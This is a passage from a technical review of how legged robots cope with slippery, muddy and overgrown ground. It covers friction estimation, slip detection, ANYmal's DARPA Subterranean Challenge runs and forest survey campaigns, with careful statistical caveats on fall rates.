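Kim and colleagues built an estimator on this principle for KAIST HOUND, a quadruped with a model predictive controller. The estimator compares the last half second of motion with the prediction of a physics model, then adjusts μ to bring the two closer. This method can fail if the first guess is bad. If μ is set to 0.8 in the model but is 0.19 on the real floor, the model predicts a planted foot, and small changes in μ do not change that prediction, so the estimate can stay at 0.8 while the real robot is slipping.

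In the exact contact rule, either the sliding speed is zero or the sideways force is at its limit. To work out which way to adjust μ, Kim and colleagues replaced this rule with a smoothed version:

v_slide (μ² F_normal² − F_side²) = ρ

Here v_slide is the sliding speed and ρ is a small positive constant. The exact rule has zero on the right-hand side. With the smoothed rule, μ always has some effect on the calculated motion, which the estimator can use to adjust its guess. It found the low friction from starting guesses between 0.05 and 1.0.

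The estimate still changes only after substantial sliding. If the feet then grip for half a second, the estimator returns to its default of 0.8, so a robot that reaches a second oily patch has to slip again before the estimate changes. The experiments tested the estimate itself, not whether it prevents falls.

Learned policies lack the same information. Kumar and colleagues tested RMA, their blind controller for the Unitree A1, on oil-covered plastic, with the robot's feet also wrapped in plastic. In the run they describe in detail, the first slip disturbed the gait. The adaptation network's summary of conditions then changed, and the robot recovered its rhythm with somewhat higher knee torque. The summary continued to reflect a slippery surface for the rest of the crossing.

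The robot succeeded in 90 per cent of runs on the oil. It had trained to walk at no more than 0.35 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes about 6 cm at a friction coefficient of 0.1. The low speed gave the adaptation network time to respond to the slip. A faster robot would travel further before the network's next update and need more friction to correct its motion.

The simulator had also changed the friction mid-walk during training. At each control step, it had a 0.4 per cent chance of drawing new conditions, or about one change every 2.5 seconds. A policy trained with constant friction within each episode doesn't encounter such changes, even if the range of friction across episodes is just as wide.

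Some robots test the ground deliberately. *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision* (2024) describes earlier work in which a six-legged robot pressed and rubbed its feet on the surface to measure friction. These motions let the foot slip under control instead of by accident, but they interrupt walking or need extra sensors.

A single friction estimate may also be wrong for some of the feet. Suppose a trotting quadruped stands on two diagonal feet that carry equal weight, one on dry concrete (μ = 0.8) and the other on oil (μ = 0.1). The robot can stop with a horizontal force of 0.2 times its weight, but not if both feet push equally, because the oily foot would slide. That foot can supply only 0.1 times the load it carries, so the dry foot has to supply 0.3 times its own load. The unequal forces then tend to twist the body.

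A model-based controller can make this adjustment explicitly. In *Two-layer adaptive trajectory tracking controller for quadruped robots on slippery terrains* (2023), a quadruped had one foot on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and its other feet on surfaces where they did not slip. The controller estimated each leg's probability of slipping and shifted sideways force away from the slipping leg until it stopped slipping.

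RMA's simulator gave the policy one friction value for all four feet, so training apparently did not include standing with one foot on oil. *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision* instead trains a network to predict friction separately for each foot.

The fastest way to walk can also change with friction. Gu and colleagues compared two gaits and two weight distributions on a biped that follows fixed rhythmic leg movements and has no learned policy. On the polyethylene sheet, the robot was fastest, at 0.26 m/s, with a high centre of mass and a penguin-like roll of the torso over the supporting leg. On the rubber floor, the same combination reached only 0.04 m/s, less than half the robot's speed with its weight lower down.

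### Friction ranges in training

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of training with varied friction on a real robot. They trained two blind policies for the Go2 on a flat simulated floor, one with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and the other with values from 0.6 to 1.0. Both training runs also varied the robot's mass and dimensions.

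The researchers then ran a fixed sequence of commands on a wet vinyl sheet, ten times with each policy, alternating between the two in case the surface changed. The robot fell in three trials with the first policy, each time while walking forwards, and in none with the second. It slipped with both policies when walking backwards. The two performed about equally well on carpet, so a test on an ordinary floor would not have shown the difference.

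Ten trials per policy is a small sample. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still occur with the first about one time in ten. A policy that falls in a quarter of trials would get through ten without a fall about one time in eighteen. Naik and colleagues do not report the friction of the wet vinyl, so it is unclear whether the second policy coped with friction below its training range or within it.

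In an indoor facility that imitates the lunar surface, the robot fell in some of its ten walks across the side of an incline when it used the friction-trained policy. With a policy trained on slopes, it either completed the crossing or stopped partway and stayed upright. Naik and colleagues suggest that the slope-trained policy may have learned to stop to avoid the penalty for falling.

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a research policy for Boston Dynamics' quadruped. It is fully learned and separate from the controller the company supplies with the robot. The simulated training floor had static friction between 0.3 and 1.0, and slightly lower friction for a foot already sliding.

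Miller and colleagues ran a physical Spot robot over plexiglass plates covered with soap and water. They report that it adapted to sudden changes in friction and recovered from slips, once staying upright after a knee hit the ground. Training episodes ended as soon as any part of a leg above the foot touched the ground, so the policy was never trained to continue after such an impact. The recovery is encouraging, but they don't report the number of trials or falls, or the measured friction of the soapy plates. The policy's top speed of 5.2 m/s was measured on a rubberized running track, so it doesn't show how well the policy performs on soap.

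Other recent quadruped policies have lower limits that are similar or higher. The table also lists ranges from *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), *ELEVATE* (2026), *KiRAS* (2026), *MorFiC* (2026) and *ODYSSEY* (2025), and from CTBC's wheeled biped.

| Policy | Friction in training |
|---|---|
| RMA, Kumar and colleagues | 0.05–4.5 |
| *CTBC* | 0.2–1.6 |
| Miller and colleagues | 0.3–1.0 static, 0.3–0.8 sliding |
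| *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* | 0.4–1.25 |
| *ODYSSEY* | 0.4–2.0 |
| *KiRAS* | 0.5–1.25 |
| *MorFiC* | 0.5–1.25 |
| *ELEVATE* | 0.6–1.4 static, 0.5–1.2 sliding |
| Naik and colleagues | 0.6–1.0 |

The oiled vinyl, the polyethylene and the powdered acrylic are all more slippery than any surface in these ranges except RMA's. A policy trained at 0.4 and above can stop from 1 m/s in half a second using at most half of the available friction, so training does little to encourage a gentler stop. Stopping that way on oil exposes the same gap in specification as the wet steel plate example.

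The published friction limits are only a rough guide to the friction a policy was trained on. Some simulators average the coefficients of the foot and the ground, so a ground value of 0.4 and a foot value of 1.0 give an effective coefficient of 0.7. A wide range can also include little slippery ground. If RMA's simulator drew values evenly between 0.05 and 4.5, only about 3 per cent were below 0.2.

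Developers have a reason not to keep lowering the minimum friction used in training: no gait can follow a brisk command at μ = 0.05, and a policy that walks the same way on every floor becomes slow and cautious on good ones. Kumar and colleagues trained such a policy for comparison, without the adaptation network's summary of conditions. It succeeded in 62.4 per cent of their simulated test episodes, against 73.5 per cent for RMA. Adapting to the floor partly avoids this loss of performance, but the policy has to detect the slip before it can adapt.

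### Detecting a slip sooner

Most slip detectors use the joint and inertial sensors that the robot already has. A planted foot should not move relative to the ground, so the software adds the foot's velocity relative to the body to the body's estimated velocity and reports a slip if the resulting speed is too high. Errors in the body estimate make this speed noisy, so a threshold low enough to catch small slips also causes false alarms on dry floors. Kim and colleagues, for example, count a foot as slipping only above 0.4 m/s.

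Liu and colleagues put the sensors in the foot instead. Their SlipSense, a rubber foot for the Unitree Go1, is 45 mm across and contains eight pressure sensors and an inertial sensor. It weighs 65 grams, compared with 51 for the original foot. A neural network converts the last 50 milliseconds of pressure readings into forces in three directions.

Slips are hard to collect and label, so the researchers trained a second network only on steps with good grip. It compresses a 50-millisecond window of foot acceleration, foot rotation and changes in sideways force, then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar steps much less accurately than ordinary ones, so the system reports a slip when the error is higher than it was for 99.5 per cent of good-grip windows.

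The Go1 trotted at up to 0.3 m/s between the laboratory floor and the oiled vinyl. All four feet carried sensors, but the evaluation used only the front left one. Cameras tracked that foot's position, and a step counted as a slip if the foot moved more than about 15 mm from where it had landed. The table compares versions of SlipSense with a conventional detector based on foot speed, over more than 200 steps.

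| Detector | Accuracy | Average size of the 30 smallest slips detected |
|---|---|---|
| Foot speed from joint and body sensors | 69.3% | 80.8 ± 35.6 mm |
| SlipSense, force only | 73.7% | 20.7 ± 4.2 mm |
| SlipSense, inertial sensor only | 83.9% | 37.3 ± 15.5 mm |
| SlipSense, both | 85.9% | 24.1 ± 6.4 mm |

The inertial sensor accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, so a developer could get much of the benefit without measuring force. Force measurements mainly help with small slips, because the sideways force fluctuates sharply when the foot starts to move.

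The 24.1 mm figure is how far the foot moved in the smallest slips that SlipSense caught, not how far it had slid when the alarm came. The conventional detector caught one slip of only 16.5 mm but missed most of the small ones. Liu and colleagues argue that detecting small slips leaves ample time for recovery, but this is untested because they have not yet connected SlipSense to the robot's controller.

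SlipSense was 85.9 per cent accurate, so it misjudged about one step in seven, most often near the 15 mm boundary. A controller that braked or crouched at every alarm would sometimes do so on a dry floor. The trials covered only uniform, rigid surfaces and one gait, and Liu and colleagues say the method needs further work for slopes and irregular ground.

### A six-legged robot on oil, ice and snow

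Another approach is to limit the sideways force before the foot slips. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a hybrid controller on Elspider-Air, a six-legged robot weighing about 30 kg. A learned policy chooses the joint targets, and a model-based layer then calculates the torques 500 times a second.

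The model-based layer works through its tasks in order of priority:

1. Obey the equations of motion and the limits on torque and joint angle.
2. Follow the policy's joint targets.
3. Keep planted feet still and their forces within the friction limit.
4. Keep the body steady.

A separate network estimates the friction coefficient μ for the third task. Because that task has lower priority than following the policy, the robot follows the policy's targets even when they require too much friction, and it may slip. The layer can still choose how to divide the force among the feet on the ground, and a six-legged robot usually has more of these than a trotting quadruped.

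To test the controller indoors, Wang and colleagues covered foam padding with oiled plastic film and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. They commanded a speed of 1 m/s and ran the same learned policy with the model-based layer and with ordinary spring-like joint control. With the layer, the robot reached the commanded speed within 0.3 seconds and its body rolled by less than two degrees. With ordinary joint control, it took a second to get close to that speed and never quite reached it. About eight seconds into the run, it slipped badly, exceeded its torque limit and knocked a joint against another part.

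Both runs used the same policy, so the result is good evidence that the added layer reduced slipping. When the estimated μ was replaced with fixed values, lower values, down to 0.1, reduced the sliding and increased the distance gained with each step. Underestimating friction may therefore be safer than overestimating it, although too low a value would leave the robot unable to follow its command.

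In simulation, Wang and colleagues counted slips of more than 4 cm over ten trials on a 20-degree slope and ten on stairs. The hybrid controller and a purely model-based one each slipped once, a learned controller based on RMA slipped twice, and a simpler learned controller slipped five times. Despite its low count, the model-based controller failed to climb the stairs.

The robot also walked on an ice rink, a slippery slope and deep snow. Wang and colleagues report that it adapted well and show photographs and video, but they do not report the number of runs, the distance covered, any falls or the friction of the ice. The outdoor trials therefore show that this hybrid robot can walk on ice, but not how often it falls. They are also weak evidence about quadrupeds, because a six-legged robot can keep three feet on the ground while it moves the other three. A trotting quadruped stands on two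 feet at a time, so if one slides, only the other is holding.

Published trials that count a learned controller's falls on real ice are very rare. As of December 2026, none of the studies described here reports such a count, and the nearest recent substitute is Naik and colleagues' twenty runs on wet vinyl. Boston Dynamics has varied friction in simulation to test its Spot controller, but engineers choose the friction coefficient of a simulated floor, while on real ice it can change between shaded and sunlit parts of the same ramp.

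## Underground: ANYmal in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

In most of the trials described so far, researchers chose a surface and repeated a short walk over it. The Subterranean Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, instead sent robots for up to an hour into underground courses that their teams had never seen. The robots had to find objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins and report each object's location. Only one person per team could command them once the robots were inside.

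Team CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, used ANYmal quadrupeds throughout the challenge, changed their walking controller twice, and won the final.

| Event | Robot | Controller | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel Circuit, August 2019 | ANYmal B | Model-based, with a terrain map | 0.3 m/s |
| Urban Circuit, February 2020 | ANYmal B | Learned, blind | 0.45 m/s |
| Final Event, September 2021 | ANYmal C | Learned, perceptive | 0.7 m/s |

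The speeds come from *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari et al., 2022). *CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich et al., 2022) instead gives 0.2 m/s for the Tunnel Circuit. DARPA had also planned a Cave Circuit for August 2020 but cancelled it.

### Mud and puddles in a mine

The Tunnel Circuit took place in a research mine in Pittsburgh. CERBERUS sent two ANYmals into each of its four runs, but they scored only one point between them. The team's other four points came from a wheeled rover, which the operator drove by joystick after both ANYmals had stopped.

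The model-based controller planned each foothold and body movement from a terrain map. Puddles corrupted the depth camera's readings, and foot slips distorted the map. As a result, the controller made wrong movements and the robot could not continue. A separate reflex steadied the body after a major slip, but the controller still had to plan the next steps from the distorted map. Miki and colleagues' learned controller later kept its balance on a slippery platform that distorted the map in the same way.

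The team also tried an ANYmal with powered wheels in place of feet. Its controller was model-based too, but it used no terrain map and trotted at a fixed rhythm. The wheels slipped in the mud, and Tranzatto and colleagues say this problem becomes more critical at higher speed. They also say they had not tested this version underground often enough beforehand.

The published evaluation describes these slips and the ground conditions that stopped the model-based robots. It does not report how many times the robots fell, so it gives no fall rate to compare with the later events.

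### A blind controller in an unfinished power plant

For the Urban Circuit, held in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State, the team switched to Lee and colleagues' blind controller, so a bad map could no longer directly cause a bad step. Separate navigation software still used the map to check up to 30 cm ahead, which is two-thirds of a second of walking at 0.45 m/s, and made the robot back away from ground it classed as impassable.

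The ANYmals now scored most of the team's seven points. Tranzatto and colleagues report that the learned controller made walking much more robust. But the team had also replaced the depth camera with a lidar that worked better on wet ground, and this event took place in a power plant rather than a muddy mine, so comparing the two events does not isolate the controller's effect.

Two of the recorded stoppages involved obstacles or stairs. In one run, a robot got stuck on an obstacle outside WiFi range, where the operator could not reach it, and its recovery software could not free it. In another, the operator steered a robot down one flight of stairs, but it could not go any further.

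Navigation also caused delays. The exploration planner, the software that chose where to search next, did not account for whether ANYmal could walk the route. It sometimes sent the robot towards impassable ground, and the robot had to stop, back up and wait for a new route.

### The course in Louisville

DARPA built the final course inside the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, with tunnel, urban and cave sections. Robots entered through a sloping tunnel and then encountered railway tracks, stairs, rocky slopes and narrow passages. Much of the course was dark, and movement set off smoke machines. DARPA rearranged the course between runs. For the scored run, without telling the teams, it also added moving obstacles, including a mechanism that closed an opening after a robot had stepped through.

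CERBERUS used Miki and colleagues' perceptive controller on the newer ANYmal C, which weighed 55 kg with its equipment. The robot could walk faster than 1 m/s, but the team limited it to 0.7 m/s. The table shows the four robots' results in the 60-minute scored run.

| Robot | Area first assigned | Time in the course | Share of that time operating | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | Tunnel | 57 min | 31% | 240 m |
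| ANYmal 2 | Cave | 60 min | 69% | 687 m |
| ANYmal 3 | Cave | 47 min | 34% | 311 m |
| ANYmal 4 | Urban | 50 min | 58% | 500 m |

Together they covered 1,738 m without a fall. They found 23 of the 40 objects, tying with the Australian team CSIRO Data61, and CERBERUS won because it had reported its last object earlier.

These figures imply that the robots operated for about 104 minutes in total, at an average speed of about 0.28 m/s. That is about 40% of the team's 0.7 m/s speed limit, so the robots spent less time walking fast than the limit suggests.

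The claim that no robot fell appears in the team's paper on the final, in Miki and colleagues' paper, and in *Winner of the World's Hardest Robotics Challenge Builds on ANYmal*, an interview with the ETH Zurich professor Marco Hutter by the manufacturer, ANYbotics. Hutter also co-wrote both papers, so the three reports are not independent. The claim is still fairly credible because DARPA ran the event and filmed the robots.

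### A foot caught in a railway track

The final also included two unscored 30-minute preliminary runs. The clearest failure caused by the ground came in the first, when an ANYmal exploring on its own got a foot stuck in a railway track where the tunnel and urban sections met. The robot kept trying to walk forward until its motors drew too much current and it shut down.

Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their controller cannot produce the movements needed to free a leg from a narrow hole, which are very different from normal walking. The triggering condition was a gap in the track that could hold a foot. One insufficiency was that the policy had not learned to pull the foot out. The map may also have contributed, because the navigation planner's grid had 4 cm cells, and a narrow gap beside a rail can easily disappear at that resolution.

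Tranzatto and colleagues report no falls in the Final Event, so they evidently did not count this shutdown as one. If it cut power to the legs, the trunk probably sank to the ground, and a stricter count might have called that a fall. Either way, the robot was out of action for the rest of the run, and a test that recorded only falls would have missed this failure.

### What stopped the robots in the scored run

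No robot shut down in the scored run, but all of them were inactive for long periods, partly because they were waiting for instructions. The operator had to check reports from four robots, and he gave no new exploration goals in the last seven minutes.

A moving obstacle caused the longest recorded blockage when it closed ANYmal 1's path in the tunnel section. After trying to continue for a while, the robot switched to a recovery behaviour that retraced its earlier route, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the operator could cancel the recovery behaviour, and the robot was outside WiFi range, so it stayed there until the end. ANYmal 4 met a similar obstacle in the urban section but was still in contact with the operator, who cancelled the recovery behaviour and sent it to explore elsewhere.

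This was an unknown hazardous scenario in the SOTIF sense until the run. The team had not designed the recovery behaviour for obstacles that move, and every part of the robot was working when it got stuck.

Errors in the terrain map caused shorter stops. At one point, drift in a robot's estimated position raised the map until the ground appeared to be at knee height. The navigation planner could not find a path because the robot's position looked impossible. The software detected the contradiction, erased the map and started again.

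ANYmal 2 got stuck on a thin scaffolding pole for about 20 seconds. *ArtPlanner* (Wellhausen and Hutter, 2023) reconstructs the event from recorded data. The robot first planned to pass the pole on the right, then switched to a shorter path on the left. It took up to half a second to start following a new path, so it had already moved to the right when the plan changed. It ended up so close that its sensors could no longer detect the pole, which disappeared from the map. The planner then sent the robot straight through the pole's position. The robot pushed against the pole until it drifted to the left and came free.

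Wellhausen and Hutter credit the walking controller with keeping the robot going. Each planned path had been safe until the pole vanished from the map. A thin obstacle, a delay and a blind spot close to the body together caused the collision, and testing the planner and the controller separately could easily miss that combination.

Low ceilings also slowed the robots. A map that stores one height per cell can show a ceiling as a wall, so a robot approaching a low passage could plan only as far as the false wall. This wall moved back as the robot advanced, so the robot moved slowly, in short stages.

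### How much a run without falls can show

Suppose that falls occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of walking d kilometres without one is

P(no falls) = exp(−λ d)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

λ_max = −ln(0.05) / d ≈ 3.0 / 1.738 ≈ 1.7 falls per kilometre

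The robots averaged about one kilometre per hour while operating, so the bound is also about 1.7 falls per operating hour. The true rate may be far lower, but this run is not enough to establish that. A robot that fell once every two kilometres on average would have had a 42 per cent chance of covering the same distance without falling.

The robots would have to walk about 30 km without falling to support a rate below one fall in ten kilometres at the same level of confidence. Adding the 2.2 km Etzel hike, which used the same controller, lowers the upper bound to about 0.8 falls per kilometre, but this assumes that the fall rate is the same on a mountain path and an underground course, which is doubtful.

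Tranzatto and colleagues list 86 full days of field tests in mines, caves and bunkers between 2018 and 2021, each with several practice missions. The list does not include falls, and the team did not use the final controller on all of these days. A log of falls from the days when they did would probably give a much tighter estimate than one hour in Louisville.

Assuming a constant rate also makes the bound too low for difficult ground, because flat corridors add distance with very little risk. Wellhausen and Hutter describe most of the final course as generally flat and easy for the controller. If only a tenth of the distance was difficult, for example, the bound for difficult ground would be about 17 falls per kilometre.

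For hazards such as rails, counting crossings would be more useful than counting kilometres. Ten crossings without a fall would still be compatible with a fall rate of about one in four.

### The ground the planner avoided

Wellhausen and Hutter designed the navigation planner ArtPlanner to keep ANYmal away from ground where it might fail. The walking controller did not choose its own route, and ArtPlanner chose it for 89 per cent of the robots' motion.

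ArtPlanner works on an 8 by 8 metre map centred on the robot. It samples possible body positions and keeps those where the trunk touches nothing and every leg can reach suitable ground. A neural network then estimates the time needed to move between neighbouring positions and the probability that the move will fail. To train this network, simulated robots attempted the same moves repeatedly while random forces disturbed them. The planner discards moves above a risk limit and looks for the path with the lowest total cost, where each move costs

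c = c_time + 5 c_risk

Time is scaled so that the longest move in the training data has a value of one. A 10 per cent risk of failure therefore counts as much as half that time, so the robot will take a long detour to avoid it.

In the cave section, the exploration planner would have sent a robot up a rocky slope that was shallow enough to climb but too rough. ArtPlanner excluded the slope from the possible routes, and Wellhausen and Hutter say they could have lost the robot if it had attempted the climb. ArtPlanner also led robots around high rails or kept them between the rails. Where a robot had to cross a rail, it turned first so that it could walk straight with the rail between its legs.

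A platform in the first preliminary run was more dangerous still, ending in a sharp drop with a wall a few metres beyond. The exploration planner set a route over the edge into the open space above the tracks. The usual methods of filling in hidden parts of the map would have shown flat ground or a gentle slope there. Miki and colleagues' controller may step off such an edge because it walks as if hidden ground continues. ArtPlanner kept the robot back by shrinking the area where it could place its feet, which left a safety margin along every large edge. Wellhausen and Hutter conclude that this margin most likely prevented a severe fall.

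On the paths ArtPlanner chose during the scored run, the average estimated risk of failure was 3 per cent per move, compared with 12 per cent on the paths the exploration planner had proposed. For the riskiest 5 per cent of moves, the estimated risk was at least 17 per cent on ArtPlanner's paths and at least 74 per cent on the exploration planner's. The comparison favours ArtPlanner because the network that guides it also calculated these risks. A failed move was also not necessarily a fall. Even so, ArtPlanner seems to have avoided much of the most difficult walking.

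Because of this caution, ArtPlanner did not plan a path up the stairs to the subway station in the scored run, although the exploration planner had proposed one. The team had kept an older version of the risk network, which overestimated the danger of stairs, because it had tested that version more thoroughly. The scored run therefore adds little to the evidence on stairs. In the first preliminary run, the operator had sent a robot down a long staircase himself, because its lidar could not detect the bottom and the exploration planner found no route.

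The 1.7 km is reasonable evidence about the whole system on similar ground for a site operator who runs the same planner, controller and speed limit. It is much weaker evidence about the controller alone, because driving the robot by joystick or replacing ArtPlanner with a less conservative planner could expose the controller to rails, edges and slopes that it rarely encountered in Louisville.

### Comparing ANYmal with Spot

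All top six teams in the final used quadrupeds, and the other five chose Boston Dynamics' Spot, whose standard walking controller was then model-based. CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was one of these five and finished fifth. In *An Addendum to NeBula*, Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2025) describe how bumps and slips on rough underground terrain degrade sensor readings, much as foot slips damaged ANYmal's map in the Tunnel Circuit. CoSTAR's software estimates a robot's motion in several ways in parallel, so if one method fails, the robot usually still has a usable estimate.

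Even if a rival's Spot had fallen once in the final while no ANYmal fell, that would not show that the learned controller was safer. If both teams' robots had the same fall rate and walked the same distance, a single fall would be equally likely for either team. The robots also took different routes under different planners. Hutter told ANYbotics that rival teams had put "big backpacks" of equipment on their Spots, while his team had changed ANYmal comparatively little. A heavy load high on the back makes any quadruped easier to tip over. A fair comparison would send both robots over the same rails and slopes with equal loads, and count crossings as well as falls.

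## Forests: bog and dense undergrowth in five ANYmal campaigns

After the Subterranean Challenge, researchers took ANYmal and its perceptive controller into forests to measure trees. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 autonomous missions over five campaigns in Finland, the UK and Switzerland. It documents two failures caused by the ground. In one, the robot sank into a bog up to its body, and in the other it tripped in dense undergrowth and fell.

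### Sixteen missions

For each mission, an operator marked a plot on a screen and software proposed a back-and-forth route across it. A local planner steered the robot around trees and bushes by sending velocity commands to the walking controller. A safety operator followed on foot with a remote control. The table gives totals across the missions in each campaign.

| Site and date | Ground | Controller | Missions | Distance | Interventions | Distance per intervention |
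|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo, Finland, May 2023 | Mostly flat conifer forest, partly boggy | Perceptive | 5 | 1,751 m | 26 | 67 m |
| Wytham Woods, UK, October 2023 | Sloping mixed forest, little undergrowth | Perceptive | 1 | 215 m | 2 | 108 m |
| Forest of Dean, UK, February 2024 | Flat oak plantation in winter | Perceptive | 1 | 665 m | 8 | 83 m |
| Wytham Woods, UK, June 2024 | Undergrowth about 50 cm tall | Blind | 5 | 761 m | 23 | 33 m |
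| Stein am Rhein, Switzerland, July 2024 | Gentle slope with less undergrowth than nearby plots | Perceptive | 4 | 728 m | 8 | 91 m |

Both controllers were learned, and neither was retrained for forests. The perceptive one was Miki and colleagues' policy, and the blind one was ANYbotics' standard controller.

The June campaign used the blind controller because it performed better in dense undergrowth, probably because plants corrupt the elevation map. That campaign had the most interventions per kilometre but also the thickest vegetation, so the table cannot show which controller is better.

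### What the operators intervened for

Mattamala and colleagues counted every command from the safety operator as an intervention, merging commands within the same ten seconds. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds and moved the robot less than 5 metres. The robot walked autonomously for more than 80 per cent of the distance.

Many of these commands were unrelated to slipping or falling. For example, the local planner sometimes steered the robot into a dead end, such as a pocket between bushes, and the operator drove it out. But in *Autonomous Forest Inventory with Legged Robots* (2024), an earlier paper on the first three campaigns, Mattamala and colleagues report that both interventions at Wytham Woods in October prevented falls after loose branches trapped the robot's legs. The published totals combine these causes, so the 67 interventions in 4.1 km are not a fall rate.

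The averages also need care. For each mission, Mattamala and colleagues calculated the mean distance between interventions as

MDBI = (1/N) Σ d_i

where d_i is the length of one uninterrupted autonomous stretch and N is the number of stretches. A mission with no interventions has a single stretch, so its score is simply the length of the mission. The robot might have gone much further, or needed help a metre later.

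*DigiForest* (Camurri, Tomelleri and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 102.5 m for Stein am Rhein. This is the mean of the four missions' scores, so a mission with one long stretch counts as much as one with eight short ones. Averaging all twelve stretches directly gives about 58 m.

Mattamala and colleagues describe the distances between interventions as Poisson-distributed, but they also say that the operator tended to intervene often in some parts of a mission and rarely in others. At Stein am Rhein, seven of the eight interventions came in the first mission. A site operator would learn more from a map of where the interventions happened than from the average distance between them.

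### Sinking in a bog at Evo

The third mission at Evo covered a boggy area near the earlier plots. The robot was walking autonomously with the perceptive controller when it sank to body level and could not continue. The researchers ended the mission after 301 metres and seven interventions.

In SOTIF terms, the bog was the triggering condition, and it activated functional insufficiencies in the planner, the controller and the body. The planner sent the robot onto ground that could not support it. The controller had been trained on rigid terrain and could not walk out. The legs were too short for the depth of the bog, and once the trunk rests on mud, the feet carry less weight and have less grip.

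The planner's formula helps to explain why the robot could enter the bog. The planner gave each cell of its terrain map a cost

c = w_trav (1 − s_trav) + w_unkn s_unkn

Here s_trav is a score for how easy the ground looks, calculated from its shape, and s_unkn is a fixed penalty for cells without data. The weights w_trav and w_unkn set how much each part counts. A flat, fully visible bog has a high s_trav and no missing data, so its total penalty is close to zero.

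Suppose that w_trav is 1, the bog scores 0.95 and firm ground covered with branches scores 0.7. The penalty per cell is then 0.05 for the bog and 0.3 for the firm ground. If the planner adds up these penalties along a route, it will cross up to six metres of bog to avoid one metre of branches. The scores are invented, but any planner that scores ground only by its shape could make this mistake.

### A fall in undergrowth at Stein am Rhein

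Much of the Swiss forest was too overgrown for the robot and difficult even for people to walk through. The researchers ran the autonomous missions in an easier plot. They also drove the robot by remote control through an area where they could not deploy it autonomously, and it tripped in very dense undergrowth and fell.

The planner was not choosing the route, so the fall must have come from the controller, the body or the operator's choice of path. Mattamala and colleagues list the perceptive controller for this campaign but do not say which controller was running when the robot fell. Whichever it was, it probably did not detect what caught the leg until the leg touched it.

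The 67 interventions do not include this fall because it happened outside the 16 missions. The figures therefore cover only plots that the researchers considered suitable. In June 2024 they could not return to the plot they had used in October at Wytham Woods because undergrowth about a metre high and dense bushes blocked the way. An operational design domain for forests would need to specify the season as well as the site.

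### Ground that a robot cannot recognize in advance

Mattamala and colleagues conclude that neither lidar nor vision could have anticipated the bog holes or the very dense undergrowth. If they are right, a rule to avoid bad ground will not work by itself, because the robot cannot measure which ground is bad. Bog looks flat, so a stricter limit on roughness would still allow it. A stricter limit on vegetation would block much of the forest, because harmless grass and dangerous vines can both look like obstacles.

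A study of a smaller robot partly supports this view. Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026), in *ForEnt*, drove a Unitree Go2 by remote control through woodland in Southampton, UK, using a blind learned controller with a fixed trot. They tested a method that learns from camera images which ground the robot can cross, training it on the first half of each walk and having it predict crossable ground in the second half.

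Four versions of the method were right 77 to 89 per cent of the time on one woodland walk, but only 11 to 20 per cent on a walk that included waterlogged ground, because they mistook bog for firm soil. The second walk was only 68 metres long, so the half used for training may have contained little bog. This kind of visual learning can fail badly on bog, but a system trained on many wet sites might do better.

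An operator can also compensate for what the sensors miss by marking wet areas before a mission or scheduling the survey for winter, when there is less undergrowth. Camurri and colleagues propose using small drones where plants are too tall and dense for legged robots.

### Sixty-nine entrapments in 1.7 km

Kirdwichai and Tarapore chose difficult ground because they wanted to record failures. They counted an entrapment when the robot stayed well below its commanded speed for more than three seconds and a person reviewing the video confirmed a failure. They recorded 69 entrapments over 1.7 km.

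| Type | Number | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 33 | A swinging leg hits the raised edge of a fallen log |
| Entanglement | 21 | Vines or other plants hold a joint, most often a knee |
| Suspension | 10 | The trunk rests on a log or thick branch and the feet lose grip |
| Soft soil | 5 | Feet sink into loose or waterlogged ground |

The Go2 got trapped once every 25 metres, while ANYmal needed one intervention every 62 metres. The two rates measure different things. ANYmal's figure includes planner errors on plots chosen for being passable, whereas the Go2 had no planner. The Go2's operator kept commanding it forward for about three seconds after it got stuck, while ANYmal's safety operator could step in before a fall. The Go2 is also smaller, so a log that ANYmal could step over may trap it.

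The breakdown of entrapments by type is more useful than the rate. Logs and vegetation caused most of them and soft soil caused only five, so a robot that handled mud perfectly would still often get stuck in a forest. However, the controller was blind, and one that could see the terrain might have stepped over some of the logs.

A humanoid did much better in a recent outdoor test. In *SOLO* (2026), it used a learned controller and a depth camera to walk 1.5 km over stairs, slopes, grass and uneven ground without a reset or physical help. A person steered it by joystick, and the route was not dense forest. By the same calculation as for the Louisville course, a robot that falls about twice per kilometre could still complete one such walk.

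### Longer legs and different feet

Mattamala and colleagues suggest longer legs and a different foot design for damp, overgrown ground, but their campaigns tested neither. In 2024 they switched from ANYmal C to ANYmal D, which has longer lower legs. However, the forests also changed, and according to the 2024 paper, the walking policy made no explicit use of the extra length.

The evidence for changing the feet is better. In *Legged Locomotion on Soft and Wet Terrains*, Godon (2025) used a machine to press moose feet into mud, then designed a silicone foot with similar split claws. This foot outperformed three simplified versions on every measure. A quadruped fitted with four of them walked faster and more efficiently on several kinds of mud. According to Research in Estonia's *robots walk better with moose feet* (2025), the modified feet halved sinking and suction and cut energy use by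 up to 70 per cent.

Godon's robot used a model-based controller. A learned policy would probably need retraining, because a foot that sticks less and spreads produces different joint readings. The researchers told Research in Estonia that they had found no disadvantages, but split feet could plausibly catch on vines, a problem that would not show up in mud trials.

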